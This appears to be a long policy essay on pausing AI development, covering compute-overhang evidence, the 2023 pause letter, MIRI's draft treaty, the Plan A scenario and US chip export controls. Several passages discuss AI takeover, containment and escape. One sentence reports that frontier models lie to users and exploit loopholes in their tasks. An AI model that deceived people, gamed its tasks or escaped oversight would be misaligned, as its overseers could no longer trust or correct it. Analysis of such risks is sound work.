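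He then tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). A 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the 2021 version. Good consumer processors became only about eight times faster over those years, and hippke attributed 50% to 70% of the improvement in play to better algorithms. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider found a similar pattern in programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. They ran 20-year-old programs on new computers and modern programs on 20-year-old computers, and concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

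These experiments show that chips can have a lot of unused potential, but not that anybody will use it suddenly. Programmers improved chess software over decades, largely through many small tricks, so the overhang in 1994 never caused a jump. None of the experiments included a pause either.

Assigning the credit is also difficult, since part of modern chess software's advantage comes from being written for larger computers. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, wanted to separate this effect from improvements that would have helped on any machine. The distinction matters for an AI pause because, if the best new methods come from working at a larger scale, researchers will find fewer of them while nobody is training larger models.

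The comparison with current AI is weaker still because the best AI systems are neural networks. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that uses one, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach the same level on a 1990s processor, and hippke found that it generally lost more strength on slow machines. Some large networks need too much memory to run on old computers at all. These differences matter less for a pause of a year or two, since chips change much less in that time. But the chess results can't show how quickly companies would use idle chips to build better language models.

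### Shah's objection to slowing down

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected to slowing AI because chips and algorithms would improve in the meantime, making it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over. He also thought that restrictions would fall mainly on careful companies. If the public called for limits on "AGI companies", for example, the rules might apply to companies with AGI safety teams but not to others that claimed to be building powerful tools. Finally, he preferred to spend his limited time developing good alignment techniques.

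Governments could deal with much of the overhang through rules on how a pause ends. In the example, suppose chip supply grows fourfold during 2027, but from January 2028 companies may double their largest training run only once every six months. AI then becomes a useful assistant in July 2028 and matches the best researchers in July 2029, the same dates as if chip supply had not grown. The limit on compute growth that Altman suggested could serve this purpose. If governments could enforce it, there would be less reason to prefer that advanced AI arrive early.

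But enforcement would be harder than during normal growth. Companies would have four times the compute the rule allowed for their largest run, so a company that broke the rule could get ahead very quickly. The rule also would not slow progress in methods. Any plan for a long delay, including the AI Futures Project's plan for 2040, has to deal with this unused compute.

A pause can be worthwhile even if progress is faster afterwards. Suppose the pause takes place in 2028 instead of 2027. By then the largest run uses 4 units and AI is already a useful assistant. Chip supply keeps growing fourfold each year, and companies again take six months to catch up. AI matches the best researchers in March 2029 instead of July 2028, so safety researchers have useful assistants for twenty months instead of twelve. The drawback is that going from 8 to 32 units then takes four months, instead of the twelve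 it would have taken without the pause.

As long as chip supply never slows, a pause followed by full catch-up adds no time overall. It gives people more time with the models that exist when the pause starts and less with the models that come next. This is a good trade if the existing models are good enough to help with safety but not yet very dangerous, and if people use the pause to prepare for the rapid growth that follows. It is a bad trade if the most useful work requires the later models.

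The problem Shah raises about careful companies comes from how a government writes the restriction. A limit on every training run above a certain size would cover a company that called its product a tool. But it would still favour companies willing to cheat, which are unlikely to be the most careful ones.

### What happened after 2023

OpenAI's efforts to increase chip supply fit badly with Altman's argument. A commenter on his essay asked why somebody worried about a compute overhang would raise money to manufacture more AI chips, as Altman was then doing. A partial answer is that no unused stock builds up if companies use the new chips as soon as they get them. But Altman wanted AGI to arrive while compute was scarce, and more chip factories make it less scarce. They also increase the overhang that a later pause would create.

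The growth of compute since 2023 supports the commenter who thought there was still a lot of room to expand. Anthropic's spending, for example, rose fourfold in the year to mid-2026. If the largest training runs kept growing at their earlier rate of about 4.5-fold a year, those of late 2026 would use around two hundred times as much compute as those of early 2023. So compute was scarce in 2023 partly because companies had not yet chosen to buy more. Demand for AI now also funds much of the investment in chips, which is a reason to expect that investment to fall during a long pause.

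The evidence on coordination is less favourable to Altman. In the same discussion of his essay, a commenter who shared Habryka's worry about ChatGPT and the race added that short timelines help with coordination only if companies seriously try to coordinate. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI expected competition between developers and between countries to increase as AI speeds up AI research, and asked American policymakers for legal certainty so that frontier companies could work together on safety. Three years after the essay, OpenAI still saw legal obstacles to some of the cooperation that an early start was supposed to make easier.

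OpenAI still supports gradual release. According to The Decoder, it later described AGI as the result of steady improvements and no longer expected one dramatic breakthrough. But a release only shows outsiders what the released model can do, and some of the most important uses of AI are now inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers had run more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with problems because AI agents did much of that work, though people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. In its June proposal, OpenAI wanted independent assessors to examine powerful systems that companies use internally, which suggests that it doesn't consider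 public releases sufficient either.

Some critics doubted that safety was ever the real reason for wanting an early start. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared Altman's essay to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The conclusion was convenient for a company that intended to build AGI anyway, which is a reason to check the premises carefully but doesn't make them false.

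By June 2026 OpenAI was putting less emphasis on when AGI should arrive and more on who should decide. It wrote that democratic institutions, rather than any single company, laboratory or interest group, should set the pace of AI innovation. It also urged the United States to invest in compute and energy and called American leadership in advanced compute a safety strategy, whereas in 2023 it had presented scarce compute as an advantage.

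The proposal would still leave important decisions with the companies. OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards, but not to approve or block releases. If CAISI missed its deadline, a company could release the model without penalty. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", presumably meaning its own staff.

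## Calls to stop: the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 draft treaty

Two months before Altman's essay, Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, asked why people who feared that AI might kill everyone had hardly considered slowing it down. Grace works at AI Impacts, the group that searched for historical examples of an overhang. People around her had spent years on plans for a superintelligence with perfectly good values, yet they thought it too ambitious to try to persuade others not to build dangerous AI. She wanted them to judge both projects by the same standard.

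She counted several things as slowing AI, including cutting its funding, moving researchers to less dangerous work, and stopping particular kinds of work until somebody could show they were safe. She tentatively thought some of this would be good, but her main claim was that people had rejected slowing AI without much thought.

### The arms race and other objections

A common objection was that the world is in an arms race, so if careful people slow down, careless ones will build advanced AI first. Grace replied that this depends on how dangerous the prize is. In her simplest arms race, building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other, so it always pays to build. She then supposed that any building at all carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, which costs each side ten units. On average, one side then gains or loses:

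| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

A country does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is building or holding back. So it matters a great deal whether each country can find out what the other is doing.

With these payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and always the worse one if it is above 90%. The payoffs count extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If it is ten times as bad, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%. The median AI researcher in a survey that Grace cites put the chance of extinction at 5% to 10%, which would seem to favour racing under the 45% threshold but falls on both sides of the 8% one. Grace stressed that she had made up the payoffs, and the conclusion clearly depends on them.

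She also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one version, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. Even then, a side should put everything into safety and give up its 50% chance of finishing first, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's AI, and a somewhat safer AI built by the rival is better than an unsafe one of its own.

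Others thought a delay of a year or two was too short to matter. Grace answered that some of the world's eight billion people could do useful work in an extra year, and that politics and public opinion can change quickly, as they did in February 2020. To the objection that regulators don't understand AI, she replied that uninformed regulation slows things down all the time. That is a good answer if the aim is to slow everything, but it doesn't address Shah's worry that badly written rules would slow the careful companies most.

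### Technologies that societies held back

Grace also disputed the idea that people always build whatever is profitable. She gave examples of technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Some of this restraint meant giving up large potential benefits. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Neglect can also delay a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from the mould until 1939.

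Editing genes in human embryos is probably her most relevant example. She points out that it could make a country more competitive, yet countries with very different cultures have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison the next year. China enforced restraint in a field where an American strategist might have expected it to race ahead.

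In one respect, AI should be easier to control than embryo editing, which a small laboratory can do. Frontier AI requires thousands of expensive chips that only a few factories can make.

The incentives favour a pause much less for AI than for embryo editing, though. Any economic advantage from editing an embryo would take about twenty years to arrive, while an AI company can sell a new model within months. Doctors who work with embryos already need licences and the approval of ethics committees, so governments could enforce a ban through existing institutions. AI developers faced no comparable oversight in 2022. Better chatbots also provoke little of the repugnance that many people feel about editing babies.

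The ban on editing embryos stayed in place after it was violated. If one violation of a ban on superintelligence could kill everyone, an equally effective ban would not be enough. The embryo ban is fair evidence that rivals can hold back without a treaty, but weaker evidence that they would do so once companies are earning billions from a technology.

### The March 2023 letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The following week the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Developers and independent experts should use the pause, the letter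 said, to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would then audit.

The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

No major developer announced that it would comply. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. That month seven companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release and share information about risks, but they did not promise to stop training larger ones.

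The letter gave companies little reason to expect their rivals to stop, so each was in the position of Grace's player who expects the other side to build. It also defined the limit by how powerful a system was, which a company can't know for certain until it has trained the system. A limit on training compute would have been easier to check.

A six-month pause might not have changed much even if companies had complied. Few companies could have surpassed GPT-4 in that time, so the pause would mainly have held back OpenAI, which said it wasn't training a successor. The signatories' best hope was probably that governments would use the time to set up lasting rules, but six months is a short time to do that.

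### Would a pause backfire?

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate on pausing AI. Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of language models, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would make catastrophe more likely in three ways. It would restrict alignment researchers to models no better than GPT-4, make a fast takeoff more likely through an overhang, and push research underground or into countries with looser rules.

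Belrose's first argument was close to Anthropic's reason for building frontier models. Before large language models existed, alignment researchers had mostly theorised, and in her view they had achieved little. The obvious reply is that researchers still had more to learn from existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that users can still trick frontier models into giving answers their developers tried to prevent, and that some models exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users. Two years after the debate, there was evidently still plenty to work on. Belrose's argument is stronger against a halt of several decades, since researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from the old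 models.

Belrose was also optimistic about alignment. She described neural networks as white boxes, because developers can read every number inside a model and training can adjust all of them. Parents and teachers have no such access to a child's brain. Scher and colleagues are pessimistic, because developers don't know what most of the numbers mean and nobody can edit them by hand to give a model a particular goal. Both claims can be true, since training might instil good behaviour that nobody understands. The main question is whether that behaviour would persist in situations unlike those in training, including ones where a model could seize power.

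A limit on how fast companies may scale up after a pause would help with the overhang, if governments could enforce it. The MIRI researchers largely accept Belrose's third argument. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The researchers conclude that a halt has to be global.

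Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is more hopeful about acting first. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. This is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, because they can learn from American models and publications, but less so once they catch up.

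### From a pause to a conditional ban

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted by Scher and colleagues). This went much further than the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause that would have ended after an agreed period regardless of what had been learned.

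A consensus on safety could take a very long time to reach, and researchers did not appear to have one in 2023. In a survey that year of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The short statement also left open who would judge whether a consensus existed and how anyone would enforce the ban in the meantime.

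### The draft treaty

The MIRI researchers' report, published the following month, contains a full draft of such a ban. It would begin a halt with no fixed end date, which the researchers expect might last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country.

The limits on training use floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the individual calculations a computer performs:

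| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below the amount of computation already used to train the best models in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded $10^{24}$. People could keep using all of these models, but training a new one on that scale would require an exemption, which the draft allows for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

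To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size could reach the lower training limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one, so the owner of an undeclared cluster this small could not easily train a prohibited model. Owners of large data centres would keep their buildings and chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

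Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. The 16-chip limit is therefore well below the size at which they are confident of catching a violator. They rely on sales records, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to find the smaller sites.

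### Limits on research

The treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training methods. Its drafters say they dislike this but see no alternative. If methods kept improving about threefold a year, a cluster of 16 H100 chips could do the work of 48 after a year, and after about two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 had done at the start. Inspectors would soon have to look for individual chips and eventually for home computers.

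Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. A different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, in which case monitoring them would achieve little.

The drafters think policing research would be practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, gather intelligence and reward whistleblowers. This seems to be the weakest part of the plan, because an idea in one person's notebook is harder to detect than a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Still, many such ideas can only be tested with a large training run, which inspectors would have a better chance of noticing.

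Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and then sanctions, and if these failed, members could disrupt their AI projects by other means. The draft borrows from arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its members scrap warships, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first years of START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is a less encouraging model, because although it probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. The drafters say precedents show that such measures are feasible, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee they would stop superintelligence.

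They also admit that no government is close to signing. Their report therefore sets out stages, beginning with measures that help governments trust each other.

### How much time a compute freeze buys

The value of the research ban depends on what would happen if governments froze compute but not research. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods add another threefold. Effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for the quality of the methods, then grows 13.5-fold a year. If transformative AI is five years away at that pace, it needs $13.5^5$, or about 450,000, times as much effective compute as today's largest runs use. If compute were frozen and methods kept improving threefold a year, reaching that level would take about 11.8 years.

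In general, if compute grows by a factor $c$ a year and methods by a factor $m$, a freeze changes a timeline of $T$ years to

$$T' = T\left(1 + \frac{\ln c}{\ln m}\right).$$

If methods improve sixfold a year, five years becomes only about 9.2, because compute was contributing a smaller share of progress to begin with.

The formula multiplies the time remaining, so an early freeze adds much more time than a late one. If methods improve at the threefold rate, a freeze ten years before transformative AI adds almost 14 years, whereas a freeze one year before adds less than a year and a half. Each tenfold cut in the permitted size of a training run adds about two more years at the same rate.

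All of this assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate without more compute. Progress may well slow, since researchers can test many ideas only in large runs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan for 2040 estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale. But AI could take over much of the research and speed it up, even on a fixed number of chips. The table starts from the same five-year timeline, with methods improving threefold a year before the freeze.

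| Yearly improvement in methods after the freeze | Years until transformative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 32 |
| 2-fold | 19 |
| 3-fold | 11.8 |
| 6-fold | 7.3 |

In the same discussion, someone who had worked on that plan for months suggested that heavy restrictions on compute supply could by themselves add 15 to 30 years to the timeline in many cases. If the timeline were otherwise five years, a freeze would add that much only if it also slowed the improvement in methods to about 1.5- to 1.9-fold a year. That is possible if researchers depend heavily on large experiments, but there is little evidence because nobody has tried a freeze.

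### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, takes nearly the opposite approach to chips. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They restrict new methods but keep building data centres. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In the scenario, the two governments first locate the existing chips. They could find 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario. The governments move these chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, set a ceiling on AI capabilities, and raise it together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Huge numbers of AIs then work on alignment inside data centres they can't escape from. Plan A incorporates part of Belrose's argument,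 because it gives alignment researchers much better models to study and work with.

The authors decided against a longer delay because they expect the deal to break down over time. Successive nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran collapsed much sooner. China or the United States might also use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project, though the authors estimate that such a project would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues recognise the same dangers but would rather extend the halt than trust AI systems to solve alignment, since those systems might themselves be misaligned.

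| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Monitored, with a low cap on training runs | Monitored, with a growing supply |
| Research on new methods | Largely banned | Published, with dangerous methods barred from use |
| Most capable AI before the restrictions end | Near the 2025 level | Level of the best human experts |
| Response to a serious breach | Sanctions, then disruption | Destruction of the offender's new data centres |
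| Expected length | Possibly decades | About ten years, longer if alignment remains unsolved |

The collapse of the Plan A deal would be more dangerous if the world had more chips by then. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that the world would have 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project expects each tenfold increase to make a runaway takeoff about five times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who broke the deal could also immediately use every published method that the governments had barred.

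The proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres somewhere China could easily attack, such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted permission to continue. If China caught the United States secretly racing to superintelligence, it would withhold permission and destroy the American data centres. The United States would do the same if it caught China racing, so neither would gain by cheating.

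The name is modelled on mutually assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack because the victim would strike back. Forethought argues that the comparison counts against the plan. Fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from striking first, but in Plan A the victim of cheating has to strike first, knowing it will then lose its own data centres. The victim would also have to destroy the offender's chip factories and robots, or the offender could soon rebuild. By the 2030s this would mean wrecking much of both economies. A president who doubted that AI takeover was a serious danger might join the race instead.

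Detection is difficult too. Radar can show that a missile is coming, but a breach of Plan A might appear only as an unusual pattern of computation that experts interpret differently. In a discussion of this problem prompted by the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author added that a country might destroy the other's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety, perhaps because its own economy depended less on data centres. If a takeoff could finish in a day, leaders would have no time to settle such doubts.

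Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips first and letting methods improve slowly. This avoids a build-up of compute, and governments could still add chips later. If they let the chip supply grow first and then changed their minds, they would have to persuade people to destroy very expensive factories and data centres. However, with plenty of chips, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, whereas more efficient models might reason in a form people can't follow. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall. Its argument for keeping options open seems sound, provided that governments can keep new methods away from secret projects.

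Kokotajlo himself is not very hopeful. His team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. He cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen, but considers that better than the alternatives.

### Would a halt concentrate power?

Both plans give governments great power over a technology that almost everybody may come to depend on. Under the draft treaty, an executive council initially made up of only the United States and China would oversee the rules for the whole world. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company could build an aligned superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it.

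This is a good reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey its owners. If it is still many decades away, the treaty would create new powers long before they prevented anything. The reply also compares two dangers without showing that the treaty would guard against the one it creates, which would depend on the details of its rules.

The draft does contain some checks. The council can act only by consensus, either country can veto the technical body's decisions, and inspectors from both must approve each medium-sized training run. These rules make it hard for one government to use the treaty against the other, but they don't protect anyone from the two acting together. They also don't stop either government from using its new powers against its own citizens. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and public transparency.

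Plan A spreads access to AI more widely, since companies in many countries would reach the frontier and the public could see how they trained their models. But it gives much less detail on how governments would settle disputes. In an episode set in 2031, the American and Chinese leaders argue over a new training method, threaten each other and eventually agree to ban it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, and that neither government would give the other such power over its economy without knowing the rules. The reply from Plan A was that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, and it invited better proposals. The draft treaty's rule that nothing happens without consent is one such proposal, though it would be a serious drawback in a plan that relies on raising the ceiling every year.

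Plan A also creates a greater danger of surveillance than the draft treaty. Governments would have physical access to the computers running most of the world's AI, and so potentially to what people asked it. According to the critic, only about 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would come with a guarantee that nobody stored customers' requests, compared with 100 billion without one. The plan would also ban further advanced open-weight models, which anybody can download and run privately. The authors answered that the plan would still work without that ban and with far more private computing. Much of the surveillance therefore seems unnecessary for safety, and a government that signed the deal could give it up. The draft treaty needs less surveillance, since people could run existing open models on small clusters without any monitoring.

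Another commenter doubted that governments would give it up. For every plan that shares power, there is a similar one in which the people carrying it out keep more for themselves, and they will prefer that version. This is a serious problem for Plan A, which depends on two powerful governments choosing the version that shares more power and sticking to it for a decade. But the same reasoning applies to a company or government that wins a race to superintelligence, and the winner would have no equally powerful rival inspecting its data centres.

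Inspection wouldn't help if the deal broke down and one country won the race that followed. Forethought worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in chips and learn the best American methods. If China then won, the likely result would be a single dictator ruling the world. Forethought still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance. But it would prefer a version that preserved more of the current balance between the two countries. China would have less reason to sign that version, because the chance to catch up is part of the deal's appeal.

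## American chip export controls and the use of a lead

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its advantage in chips through export controls, without any agreement with China. Under these controls, a company needs a government licence to send certain goods abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and decides on licence applications. The rules also cover many foreign products that depend on American technology, so they apply to Nvidia's chips even though the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

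### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. It restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it legally in China. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of these chips to train the model that R1 is based on. A year after the first rule, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by restricting chips based mainly on processing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power, for Chinese customers.

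The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended export controls to more chipmaking equipment and to the fast memory that AI processors need. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to much of the world, but the US government never enforced it. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the H20 chip, then cleared the chip for sale a few months later.

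In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Under the implementing rule (Federal Register, 2026), the bureau reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Exporters must show that their sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. A company's shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half its shipments of that product to American users. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

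The US cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. But about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong by November 2026 because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said that it was no longer shipping them, but didn't explain why.

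Two days earlier the bureau had issued a rule on remote access. A Chinese company that could not buy an American chip could often rent time on one in a third country. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect if they want to continue. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

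The limit on remote access equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the training speeds in the MIRI draft treaty, that many chips could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. A company could therefore still train a respectable model on rented chips below the limit, but nothing close to the frontier of late 2026. The rule may also face a court challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had previously told companies that export law did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to change this. Congress has not passed the bill.

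### Slowing a rival and slowing the frontier

Delaying transformative AI is not an official aim of the controls. They were first meant to keep China from using advanced chips for military purposes and for the AI that supports them. The January 2026 rule refers to maintaining American technological superiority. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions.

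Suppose an American company would build a dangerous system in January 2030 and a Chinese company would build one six months later. If export controls delay the Chinese company by another six months, the first dangerous system is still built in January 2030. The extra time makes that system safer only if the American company uses the time to develop it more slowly.

The controls might even speed up frontier AI development. Chip factories can't expand quickly, so a chip that TSMC doesn't make for China may go to an American company, and the January 2026 rule is meant to give American customers priority. Lost sales could also slow development by leaving Nvidia with less money to design new chips. China once accounted for at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue. But RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reported that Nvidia's quarterly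 revenue had grown 73% with very limited sales to China, so the loss does not seem to have held Nvidia back much.

### The lead as time for caution

The usual objection to slowing down in one country is that a rival would overtake it. If American companies pause to make their systems safe and Chinese ones don't, a Chinese company may build superintelligence first, with whatever precautions it chooses, and the Chinese government may gain lasting power over everyone else. A longer lead weakens this objection because the leader can pause and still be ahead.

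Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead on extra alignment work during takeoff. He thought it could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

In Gan's scenario, a year's pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, or by almost three percentage points a month. At that rough rate, export controls that add two months to the lead could reduce the risk by about six points, but only if the United States spends both months on caution.

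### How large the lead is

Estimates of the lead vary partly because they compare different things. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, found in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall on its index of general capability. Many leading open models are Chinese, but this comparison groups models by whether people can download them, not by country. When Epoch compared countries, it found that Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023. Both figures leave out models that companies have not released.

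Tests of a single skill measure a lead more narrowly. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tests models on hacking tasks, and comparing two models' results shows how far the follower is behind in that one dangerous ability. A company could catch up in hacking well before or well after it caught up in general.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China in raw capability at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies currently learn from American ones, and they would soon have nothing new to copy. One way they learn is distillation, in which a company sends a large number of questions to a leading model and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce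 such answers itself. Companies can also use methods that American researchers have published, or steal unpublished ones.

The two estimates together imply how fast China could move alone. If the lead is $L$ months of progress at China's present pace and China needs $T$ months to close it after an American halt, its average speed in that time is

$$s = \frac{L}{T}$$

of its present speed. With $T = 12$ and $L$ between four and eight, $s$ is between a third and two-thirds. The MIRI researchers' estimate that China would catch up in about six months is close to the raw lead, so it seems to leave little room for China to slow down.

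Export controls could also make a lead last longer by slowing China's independent progress. If a halt begins with a six-month lead and China could manage half its present speed alone, it catches up in twelve months. If a shortage of chips reduces its pace to 40% of its present speed, it needs fifteen. The calculation assumes a steady pace, which is unlikely. Chinese companies could keep distilling the existing American models for some time, so they would probably gain ground quickly at first and more slowly later. Beijing might also respond to the opportunity by spending much more.

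Theft could end the lead at once. If spies copy the weights of a finished model (the numbers set by training), they get its abilities without training anything. Chip controls would still matter, because a country with fewer chips could run fewer copies of the stolen model and do less research with them. This difference could be important if the model can automate AI research.

### Could slowing down lengthen the lead?

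The AI Futures Project thinks the United States might end up further ahead at the most dangerous capability levels if its companies slowed down while rushing to improve security. American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government. If they race to build a superhuman system under present conditions, China may have the same system very soon afterwards.

A made-up example illustrates when this would work. If the American company goes at full speed, it builds the system six months before China does, but its lead shrinks to one month if China steals the system. If the company slows down and builds the system six months later, China has less to copy and takes three months longer than it otherwise would. The company's lead is then only three months without theft, and still one month with it.

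| Chance of theft at full speed | Chance of theft after slowing down | Average lead at full speed | Average lead after slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 80% | 60% | 2.0 months | 1.8 months |
| 30% | 10% | 4.5 months | 2.8 months |

Slowing down lengthens the lead here only if theft is very likely at full speed and better security makes it much less likely. In the first two rows, the chance of theft has to fall below 50% for the company to gain anything. China's progress must also depend heavily on American progress. If the delay didn't slow China, six months would use up the whole lead, however good the security.

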